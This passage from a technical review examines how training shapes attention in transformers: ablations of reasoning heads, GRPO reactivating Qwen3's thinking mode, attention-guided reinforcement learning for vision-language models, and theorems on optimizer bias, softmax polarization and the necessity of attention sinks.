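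| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Base-model heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem. On AMC, removing the base-model heads from the smaller model did more damage than removing the reasoning heads. In the 7B model, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score by four problems, and removing either of the other groups raised it by three or four. With one answer per problem, chance alone could give each AIME score a standard deviation of up to 9 points. The 7B results are therefore not good evidence that the reasoning heads help or hurt performance.

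In the most dramatic result, which concerns supervised fine-tuning, removing about ten of the new heads reduced every benchmark score almost to zero. But these scores were compared with those of the intact base model before fine-tuning. If Park and colleagues also removed the heads from the base model, its collapse would mean that it already depended on these supposedly new heads. Removing the TriviaQA heads from the smaller distilled model also reduced its scores to zero, so a collapse does not show that a head is specific to reasoning.

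The effect of changing the heads' strength is also unclear. The researchers scaled the outputs, in the base model, of the heads that had emerged under GRPO on GSM8K. Halving the outputs raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 56% to 63%, and increasing them by 30% raised it to 60.2%. Both changes lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If the heads simply helped with one benchmark and hindered the other, opposite changes should have had opposite effects.

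Setting a head's output to zero also removes the part that is the same for every input, which later layers may rely on. Park and colleagues therefore ran a pilot test on AMC in which they replaced outputs with their averages instead. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they chose reasoning heads or base-model heads. They acknowledge that zeroing only tests whether a model can do without a group of heads altogether.

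### Reinforcement learning and the empty think block

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, avoided the problem of different prompts by giving the original and trained models the same text. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in non-thinking mode, where the prompt ends with an empty think block that consists of an opening and a closing marker, each followed by a blank line.

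The largest model (8 billion parameters) improved from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Zhu and colleagues suspected that training had partly switched the thinking mode back on instead of teaching the model new ways to solve problems.

To measure this, they ran the original model on the same answers with the thinking and non-thinking prompts and recorded its average internal vector at a middle layer. The difference v between the two averages gives a direction from one mode to the other. If an intervention or further training moves the average vector in the non-thinking mode by δ, the shift towards thinking is

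α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

An α of 0 means no movement in this direction, and an α of 1 means as much movement as switching modes produces. For example, if v is (2, 0) and δ is (1, 1), α is 0.5, and the movement perpendicular to v doesn't count. After GRPO, α was 0.56 for the largest model.

Zhu and colleagues then measured attention directly. In the original models, about 90% of heads gave less than 1% of their attention to the empty think block, while five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10%. They zeroed the answer's attention to the block and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. The table shows the resulting α in the original models.

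| Heads with no attention to the block | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| The 5% that attended to it most | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| A random 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to overwritten weights applies here too. However, deleting the block from the prompt gave nearly the same result, with an α of 1.03 for the largest model. The model computed all its own weights in that test, so the effect is unlikely to come only from overwriting the weights.

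The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning acts through the same heads by copying the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original, with both models given the same tokens. In the largest model, copying head 19 of layer 18 alone produced 44% of the trained model's shift towards thinking. This head gave the think block 25% of its attention, more than almost any other head did. In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended to the block most. The effects also appeared on 60 answers that the researchers had not used to rank the heads.

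The heads influence one another, so the 44% figure isn't a share of a total. In the largest model, their separate effects add up to two and a half times the whole shift. Even so, it would be very unlikely for all three leading heads to attend so strongly to the block by chance.

The experiment supports the claim that training reused existing heads, but it doesn't show that their attention weights changed. Zhu and colleagues measured attention to the block only in the original models, and they copied outputs, not weights. After training, the heads might attend less to the block, or attend to it as before but pass on something different. They also tested parts of the GRPO update separately. Accuracy was 19% for the original model, 34% with the update only in the query, key and value matrices and the first part of each feed-forward block, and 43% with the full update. Applying only the query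 and key updates would isolate the parameters that turn a head's inputs into attention scores.

Zhu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the higher accuracy itself depends on the thinking mode. They identified eight directions in each layer's vectors that distinguish the two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced only the part of its vectors along these directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed 75% of the gain from training. Replacing the part along eight random directions had almost no effect.

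Training consistently moved the model towards thinking, although the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Zhu and colleagues found that, within groups of answers to the same question, the correct ones tended to resemble the thinking mode slightly more. A single GRPO step on these answers raised α by 0.0075, but a step with the advantages shuffled within each group lowered it by 0.0022. A reward for correct answers can therefore favour an existing way of working whenever that way of working makes correct answers more common.

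Reinforcement learning could build on the thinking mode these models already had. A model without one might need to develop new behaviour, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning always reuses existing attention patterns.

### A reward for the answer and a term for attention

Adding an attention term to the loss can have a much clearer effect on where heads attend, as the experiments with text classifiers showed. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-4B, which answers questions about images, by comparing reinforcement learning with and without an attention term.

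Their term applies to ten localization heads, which attend strongly to the part of an image that contains the answer. The researchers found these heads using questions with the relevant regions marked, without checking whether the model answered correctly. Zeroing four of them lowered accuracy on 1,396 questions by 13.2 points more than zeroing four random heads in the same layers (95% interval: 10.9 to 15.5 points). This is much firmer evidence than a change of one AIME problem.

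For each head, let p(G) be the share of its attention to the image that falls on the relevant region G, and p(B) the share on an equally large area of background. The head's preference for the evidence and the loss are

preference = p(G) / (p(G) + p(B))

L_attention = −ln(preference)

Wang and colleagues average this loss over the heads and over the points in the reasoning where an object name or a count appears. If the object receives 6% of a head's attention to the image and the background area 2%, the preference is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Halving the head's attention to the whole image would change neither number, so the loss affects how the heads distribute attention within the image, not how much they attend to it.

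Both runs started from the same copy of the model and used the same questions in the same order for 50 steps. Only one run added the attention term, which it applied to correct answers. To measure preference, the researchers ran every version of the model on the same saved answers, so differences between versions do not come from different wording. V* is a set of questions about small details in photographs. The last row covers all 1,396 questions.

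| Measure | Before | Reward only | Reward and attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference on training questions | 0.760 | 0.761 | 0.860 |
| Preference on V* | 0.844 | 0.842 | 0.895 |
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 75.7% | 76.6% |

If a single head's preference rose from 0.844 to 0.895, it would go from placing 5.4 times as much attention on the object as on the background to placing 8.5 times as much. The reward alone left the average preference almost unchanged.

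The gradients at the start of this training suggest why. Wang and colleagues estimated how each part of the loss would change the heads' preference in eight groups of answers. The attention term would have raised the preference in all eight groups, and the reward in only two. In groups with only correct answers, the reward had no effect because all the advantages were zero. In mixed groups, the reward's gradient was much larger than the attention term's but did not consistently raise or lower the preference.

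This fits with Zhu and colleagues' results, even though the reward consistently changed the model in their experiment. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it can push attention steadily in one direction only if the differences between correct and wrong answers favour that direction. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, correct answers resembled the thinking mode more often than wrong ones did. In the groups that Wang and colleagues examined, rewarding correct answers did not consistently favour more attention to the evidence.

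The comparison is limited because the starting model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning with the same attention loss, so its preference was already high. A reward for correct answers might have more effect on a model with less focused heads, or if training ran for more than 50 steps. Wang and colleagues also trained each version only once.

The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on attention. The two runs differ in accuracy by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.2. Better-focused heads may help the model, but this experiment doesn't show that they do. Two models can again have clearly different attention and nearly the same accuracy. Here the extra term directs attention towards useful evidence, whereas before it directed attention away from another model's choices.

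### Using attention to decide which steps get credit

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, let attention influence reinforcement learning without training the weights directly. Their method looks for moments when a model turns back to the image after a stretch of reasoning in words. If Cₜ is the average attention to the image when the model writes token t, and bₜ is the average of C over the previous 16 tokens, the signal is

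zₜ = max(0, Cₜ − bₜ) / bₜ

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a signal of 0.5, while a fall gives 0.

The method rescales this signal within each answer and uses it to set how much credit for the final result passes back to earlier tokens. Suppose credit is normally multiplied by 0.90 at each step, but by 0.99 at a strong return to the image. A reward of 1 then becomes 0.81 after two ordinary steps and 0.89 after one ordinary step and one return. The signal also affects the model's estimate of the expected reward. Training treats the attention signal as a fixed number, so its gradient never directly specifies where a head should attend.

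On HallusionBench, which tests whether models make claims that an image doesn't support, the method scored 66.6% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 62.8% for ordinary GRPO. Its advantage was similar with two other models. These results are averages over eight seeds, so they are less vulnerable to one lucky run than the other reinforcement learning results.

When Kang and colleagues let the gradient pass through the attention signal, the score fell to 60.8%, lower than with ordinary GRPO. One possible reason is that training could then change the attention signal to alter the credit instead of improving the answers. Wang and colleagues' term carries less of this risk because it compares attention with regions that people marked in advance.

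The two studies also seem to disagree about whether more attention to the image helps. Wang and colleagues boosted the image's attention scores in four localization heads at every step, and accuracy hardly changed. Kang and colleagues boosted attention only at places in failed answers where the model should have returned to the image, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points. The same boost at random places lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The timing may explain the difference, although the studies also used different models and tests.

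Kang and colleagues found that ten heads accounted for more than 40% of the returns to the image. This is further evidence that a few heads do much of the visual processing, but it doesn't show that their method concentrated the attention more than ordinary GRPO would.

They compare the methods with a measure called revisit-aware propagation (RAP), which is higher when the model returns to the image at tokens that receive more credit. RAP rose during training and ended higher with their method than with GRPO. But an answer with no reward adds nothing to RAP, so the higher RAP may partly reflect more correct answers. If correct answers have an average signal of 0.3 and wrong answers get no reward, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% would increase RAP from 0.18 to 0.21 with no change in attention. Comparing the attention signal on a fixed set of answers, as Wang and colleagues did for preference,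 would separate changes in attention from changes in accuracy.

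## What mathematics says training leaves open and what it forces

Every result described so far comes from measuring particular trained models. A theorem can cover all the training runs that meet its assumptions, but the models in such theorems are much simpler than the ones people use. Researchers have proved that the optimizer, the loss and the softmax function can each bias attention towards a particular pattern. There is also a task that almost completely determines the softmax attention pattern, however the model is trained.

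### Optimizers and the widest margin

Consider a classifier with one attention layer and a fixed final layer v, so that training changes only where the model attends. Its output for a text is

f(X, z) = vᵀXᵀ softmax(XWz)

where the rows of X are the token vectors, z is the token that supplies the query, and W is the product of the query and key matrices. The sign of f is the predicted label.

Each token x has a fixed usefulness, y·vᵀx, where y is the true label, +1 or −1. The loss is lowest when the most useful token has all the weight. A softmax can only approach this allocation by widening the gaps between the scores, so W grows without limit. Its direction can still converge, and once W is large, the direction determines which token gets nearly all the weight.

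For gradient descent, Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that W approaches the direction of the solution to this problem:

minimize ‖W‖ subject to (x* − x)ᵀWz ≥ 1 for every other token x in every training text

Here x* is the selected token in a text, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The selected token's score must exceed every other token's score by at least 1, and ‖W‖ must be as small as possible. Such a W separates the selected tokens from the rest by the widest possible margin for its size, as a support vector machine does for two classes of data points.

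Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan (2024), in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent*, extended this result to a family of optimizers that take their steps in transformed coordinates. For an entry w of W with gradient g, the update is

sign(w)|w|ᵖ⁻¹ ← sign(w)|w|ᵖ⁻¹ − ηg

where η is the step size and p is a number above 1. With p = 2, this is ordinary gradient descent. After k steps, the direction again converges,

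W(k)/‖W(k)‖ₚ → W*/‖W*‖ₚ

but W* now solves the problem above with a different norm, ‖W‖ₚ = (Σ|w|ᵖ)^(1/p). The choice of optimizer therefore sets which W counts as the smallest.

The paper illustrates the separator with two short texts. One has the tokens (5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has the same tokens with their signs reversed. In each text, the token to select comes first and also supplies the query. If Wz = (a, b) for the text with positive signs, both texts give the condition 5a − b ≥ 1. The smallest solution is (0.192, −0.038) for p = 2 and (0.184, −0.082) for p = 3. (The paper prints the solution for p = 2 under p = 3, apparently by mistake.) A higher p penalizes the largest entry more heavily, so that entry shrinks and the smaller one grows in magnitude.

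To see how this affects attention, suppose training has made W 40 times as large as in these solutions. A new text has the same query, (5, 0), but contains the tokens (2, 4) and (1, 1).

| Optimizer | Wz before scaling | Weight on (5, 0), training text | Weight on (2, 4), new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | (0.192, −0.038) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| p = 3 | (0.184, −0.082) | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The models trained with the two optimizers agree completely on the training texts but attend to different tokens in the new one. If W kept growing, the attention weights on the new text would approach 1 and 0.

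The proof uses the fact that softmax weights fall exponentially with the gap between scores. When W is large, nearly all the weight outside the selected token is on the tokens with the smallest margin, so the gradient is almost entirely a sum of multiples of (x* − x)zᵀ for those tokens. Mirror descent adds these terms up in the transformed coordinates, and a matrix whose transformed entries are such a sum solves the margin problem for that p. The harder part is to show that W stays within a cone around the direction of that solution.

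The theorem requires small training steps and a W that starts inside such a cone with a large enough norm. The starting point also affects which tokens training selects, because a selected token only has to be more useful than its closest rivals, not the most useful in the text. So even in this small model, the attention weights on new texts depend on the optimizer as well as the data, and in some cases also on the initial values.

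Convergence can also be extremely slow. For gradient descent, the upper bound on the distance from the final direction after k steps shrinks in proportion to (ln ln k)²/ln k, which falls by only 8% between a thousand and a million steps. The actual distance can be smaller, and in simulations with p = 1.75, 2 and 3, the average distance over 100 trials approached zero only for the matching solution. But a real training run may stop well before the optimizer's preferred direction is visible.

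The theorem doesn't explain why AdamW gave more stable heads than Adam in Bali and colleagues' experiments. Neither optimizer belongs to this family, and the argument requires W to grow without limit, which weight decay counteracts.

Julistiono and colleagues also trained small transformers on film reviews. Accuracy was 83.4–83.7% with p = 1.1 and 81.1–82.2% with gradient descent. In three of five sample sentences, the model trained with p = 1.1 attended better to the word that GPT-4o picked as decisive, but five sentences are too few to support a general claim. The researchers also found fewer large entries in the query and key matrices with p = 1.1 and infer that this model selects tokens more strongly. This does not follow, since a matrix of zeros is as sparse as possible but gives every token the same weight.

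### Reconstructing patches or matching images

Vision transformers that learn to reconstruct hidden patches attend differently from those trained contrastively, but the models researchers compared also differed in other ways. Huang, Wen and colleagues proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) that a similar difference arises in a model simple enough to analyse completely.

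The model has one layer with one head. Training changes only a single matrix Q, which produces the attention scores. Q starts at zero, so every patch first attends equally to all the others. Training follows the gradient of the average loss over all possible images, so there is no random seed to cause differences between runs.

The images are artificial, and each is divided into areas whose patches all show the same feature. One area, the global area, has many more patches than any local area, much as an animal may fill more of a photograph than any single part of the background. Different groups of images divide the patches differently, so a patch's position alone is not enough to determine which other patches are in its area.

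For reconstruction, the model predicts a hidden patch as the attention-weighted average of the visible ones. For contrastive learning, it averages these outputs over all patches to describe the whole image, and two partly hidden versions of the same image should get similar descriptions. Let A(i → R) be the share of patch i's attention on the visible patches of area R, and let P be the number of patches. At the end of training,

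reconstruction: (1 − A(i → own area))² ≤ O(ε) for every hidden patch i

contrastive: 1 − A(i → global area) = 1/poly(P) for every patch i

where ε is the remaining excess loss, which can be as small as one likes, and poly(P) is a large power of P. The contrastive result holds with high probability. So hidden patches in different areas end up attending to different places under reconstruction, while all patches attend to the same place under the contrastive loss.

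The gradients at the start of training show why. Suppose an image has 100 visible patches, 60 in the global area and 10 in each of four local areas, and the hidden patch belongs to a local area. The last two columns show how fast gradient descent initially changes the patch's score for each area, in arbitrary units. The contrastive column includes only the term that makes the two versions of an image more alike.

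| Area | Starting weight | Reconstruction | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global area | 0.6 | −0.18 | +0.12 |
| The patch's own area | 0.1 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Each other local area | 0.1 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Only the patch's own area contains the feature the model has to reconstruct, so attention anywhere else adds error. The global area adds the most error because it starts with the most attention weight, so training first reduces attention there. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the global area is large enough, training has two phases, with attention to the global area falling before attention to the patch's own area grows.

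Under the contrastive loss, the two descriptions match perfectly whenever all the attention is on a single area, no matter which area it is or where the patch lies. Attention settles on the global area because that area starts ahead and its lead reinforces itself. A local area would work equally well in this simplified calculation, so the final pattern depends on the starting point as well as the loss.

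The two models in the proof differ in more than their loss. In the reconstruction model, the scores depend on the content and position of both patches, but in the contrastive model they depend on the position of one and the content of the other. The contrastive version also adds noise to the images and a penalty on large values of Q. The gradients in the table do not rely on any of these differences, which suggests the loss is the main cause.

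Real images are much messier, because features overlap and patches within an area differ. A model with several layers and heads could also use some heads for the main object and others for local detail, and the theorem cannot describe that division.

### How softmax favours a single position

Attention can become concentrated even when concentration does nothing for the task. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied the last step of an attention head on its own, the multiplication of value vectors by softmax weights. For a binary label, their loss is

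L = ln(1 + exp(−β*·Vs)), with s = softmax(a)

where β* is a fixed classifier, V contains one value vector for each of n positions, and a contains their scores. Training can change every number in V and a freely. Many solutions are equally good, because if all the value vectors are the same, any weights give the same output.

Let uⱼ = β*·vⱼ be the evidence at position j, and let ū be the weighted average of the evidence. Under gradient flow, these quantities change at the rates

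duⱼ/dt = γ‖β*‖² sⱼ

daⱼ/dt = γ sⱼ(uⱼ − ū)

where γ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. The equation for the scores is the same gradient as in the small film-review classifier. What matters here is how it combines with the equation for the evidence. A position with above-average evidence gains weight, and a position with more weight gains evidence faster, so any lead grows.

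Varre and colleagues prove that if the weights start equal and the evidence values all differ, the position with the most initial evidence ends up with all the weight. If that is position 1 and δ is the smallest initial gap in evidence, every other position j satisfies

sⱼ/s₁ ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ/n)∫γ dt)

The proof first shows that no position overtakes another, so the gaps in evidence can only widen. The integral then grows without limit, in proportion to ln t, so the ratio tends to zero.

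Again, the limit may be a long way off. With two positions and a β* of length 1, the two equations imply that

cosh(a₁ − a₂) − 1 = ½(D² − D₀²)

where D is the gap in evidence and D₀ is its initial value. If D₀ is close to zero, a weight of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7, and a weight of 0.99 requires a gap of about 9.8. Meanwhile, γ shrinks exponentially as the evidence grows. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore takes more than a thousand times as long as reaching 0.9.

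The loss affects how far this process goes. Under squared error, γ falls so quickly that its integral stays finite, and the weights generally don't concentrate entirely on a single position. A sigmoid or a ReLU turns each score into a weight separately, so replacing the softmax with either one removes the comparison with the average. Varre and colleagues saw no such polarization when they simulated these replacements.

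In this model, training therefore pushes the attention weights towards a single position, but the random initial values determine which one. Two seeds could produce equally sharp attention maps that highlight different positions.

A real transformer has less freedom, because it uses the same matrices to compute the scores and value vectors for every text. Most of the analysis also assumes that the gradient keeps pointing along β*, which may not happen in practice.

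Some evidence suggests that the tendency persists in fuller models. In one experiment, transformers had to classify sequences in which each token alone revealed the label, so any attention map would have worked. With one softmax layer and one head, changing a single token could easily reverse the prediction, as expected if most of the weight were on one token. The effect faded with more heads and layers. The researchers also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalized sigmoid attention, which their developers had trained with matched settings and computing power. The softmax heads typically put a larger share of their attention on a single token.

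### A task that requires an attention sink

The results on optimizers, losses and softmax describe the solutions training tends to reach. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that any such model that succeeds at a certain task must have attention sinks, regardless of how it was trained.

Each sequence in the task begins with a marker that carries no content. Every other token contains random numbers and a label that shows whether it is ordinary or the sequence's only trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it has to output zero.

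Suppose the marker is followed by two ordinary tokens with contents 3 and 5, and the value matrix passes contents on unchanged. If the token containing 5 gives a weight of 0.6 to the marker and 0.2 to each ordinary token, the output is 1.6 instead of zero. If it gives 0.99 to the marker and 0.005 to each ordinary token, the output is 0.04. The weights must sum to one, and only weight on the marker adds nothing to the output.

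For one softmax layer, the theorem makes this precise. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model whose worst error is at most η satisfies

α(i, 1) ≥ 1 − ε at every position i except the trigger

with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random sequences. Here α(i, 1) is the weight that position i gives to the marker, which therefore acts as an attention sink.

The proof also shows that a model can't get around this by learning a value matrix that turns ordinary tokens into zero, which would let it attend to them without producing any output. The model has to use the same value matrix at the trigger. Suppose two ordinary tokens differ in one of their numbers, the matrix turns both into almost zero, and each is placed in front of the same trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs are nearly the same apart from a part that depends only on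 the trigger, so at least one of them must be wrong.

ReLU attention replaces each negative score with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU layer that solves the task exactly without putting any weight on the marker. Its scores are positive at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Where the scores are zero, the attention weights are too, so the layer outputs zero. The necessity proof also covers other kinds of attention if the total weight cannot fall below some positive minimum and adding a token never raises the weight on existing ones.

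The guarantee is much weaker with several softmax layers, where at least one layer must have a sink for at least one token that is neither the marker nor the trigger. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the marker almost no weight while other heads had strong sinks. The theorem also omits the residual connections of real transformers, though the multi-layer experiments included them.

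The guarantee applies only to models whose worst error is small enough, and the theorem does not give a practical value for that threshold. A head in a language model may not need such precision, because later layers could correct a small unwanted output or make no use of it.

Some real heads behave much like the model in the proof. Ran-Milo cites a head that Barbero and colleagues described in Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B with varied attention on code and a sink on Wikipedia text.

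### Sinks in trained language models

Whether language models develop sinks in practice, and how many, is an empirical question. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured this in texts of T = 64 tokens. For each head, they averaged the weight that all the tokens give to the first one:

α₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ A(i, 1)

They count a head as having a sink if α₁ exceeds 0.3, and report the percentage of such heads, averaged over 100 texts. If every token attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens, α₁ would be about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times the value equal weights would give.

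| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Attention sinks occur even in random sequences, so they cannot depend much on what a text is about. They disappear in three of the models when all the tokens are the same. Gu and colleagues prove that these models then compute the same internal vector for every token, so the first token no longer stands out. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, which still distinguishes the repeated tokens.

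Later training changed the attention sinks only slightly in most of the models tested. In LLaMA3-8B, the share of heads with a sink was 99.0% before training for chat and 98.9% afterwards. The largest change was in Mistral-7B, where the share fell from 97.5% to 88.3%.

To find out what produces sinks, the researchers trained small language models from scratch, with 10 layers, 8 heads per layer and about 60 million parameters outside the word embeddings. In their standard setup, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common as training continued. With a lower learning rate, they appeared later and were less pronounced, even when the researchers trained for more steps to compensate. Weight decay had a large effect:

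| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the number of heads with a sink from about 12 to 33 out of 80, while the loss on new text rose by only 0.08. The cutoff at 0.3 may exaggerate this difference, since many heads could have moved from just below to just above it. The table also has only one result per setting, so a difference of a few points could be due to the seed.

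The data and the loss also affected the sinks. When the researchers trained on too little text, the models overfitted and the sinks disappeared. When they let the model read a five-token prefix in both directions and trained it to predict only what followed, sinks appeared on other tokens in the prefix, not only the first. Models with unnormalized sigmoid attention and up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks, which is consistent with the contrast between softmax and ReLU in the trigger task.

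### Why the theorem and the experiments are compatible

These experiments seem at first to contradict the theorem. Ran-Milo concludes that sinks are not an artifact of optimization, but Gu and colleagues made them more or less common by changing optimizer settings.

The theorem applies only to models that solve the trigger task almost perfectly. The model with a weight decay of 5 had almost no sinks, but it was also very bad at predicting text, so it is not a counterexample. No one has proved that predicting text requires heads that stay inactive until a trigger appears. The heads in Gemma and Llama make this plausible for some of what language models do.

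Even if language modelling does contain such tasks, the theorem for several layers requires only one sink somewhere in the network, so a model with sinks in 12 heads and a model with sinks in 33 heads would both satisfy it. If part of the task requires softmax attention to do nothing, the task and the architecture together can force a sink to exist, while the training procedure affects how many heads develop one, how early and how strongly.

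Training may also determine which token becomes the sink. The trigger task has only one token without content. If each sequence began with two such markers, the output would be zero whether the head split its weight equally between them or gave it all to one. The argument behind the theorem should then force only their combined weight to be close to 1. Varre and colleagues point out that a head could produce a constant output by spreading its attention over several tokens, so the need for such an output doesn't explain why the weight gathers on one. They attribute this concentration to the polarizing effect of softmax during training, whereas the necessity theorem explains why the weight leaves the informative tokens.

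This freedom across training runs also differs from non-identifiability, in which different attention weights would produce the same output within a single trained model. The necessity theorem covers all models that could solve the task, including those with entirely different parameters.

In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies of attention sinks. They describe the requirement that softmax weights sum to one as a widely discussed explanation. Other research they list traces sinks to unusually large internal values or treats them as a kind of built-in bias. Recent work has turned to removing sinks, for example with gates that can switch a head off or with modified softmax functions.

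Estimates of how common sinks are can be hard to compare because researchers define them differently. One criterion in the survey requires a token to receive more than 1,000 times the average total attention. That average is exactly 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. A text of 64 tokens therefore cannot contain a sink by that criterion, yet Gu and colleagues found sinks in nearly every head of some models at that length.

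Su and colleagues also argue that a token is a sink only if it receives high attention and contributes little information. An attention map shows only the attention. In the trigger task, every successful single-layer model would place a weight of 0.99 on the marker, which would correctly show that the head was passing on almost nothing from the other tokens. But someone who took the weight as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that the marker was the most informative part of the sequence.
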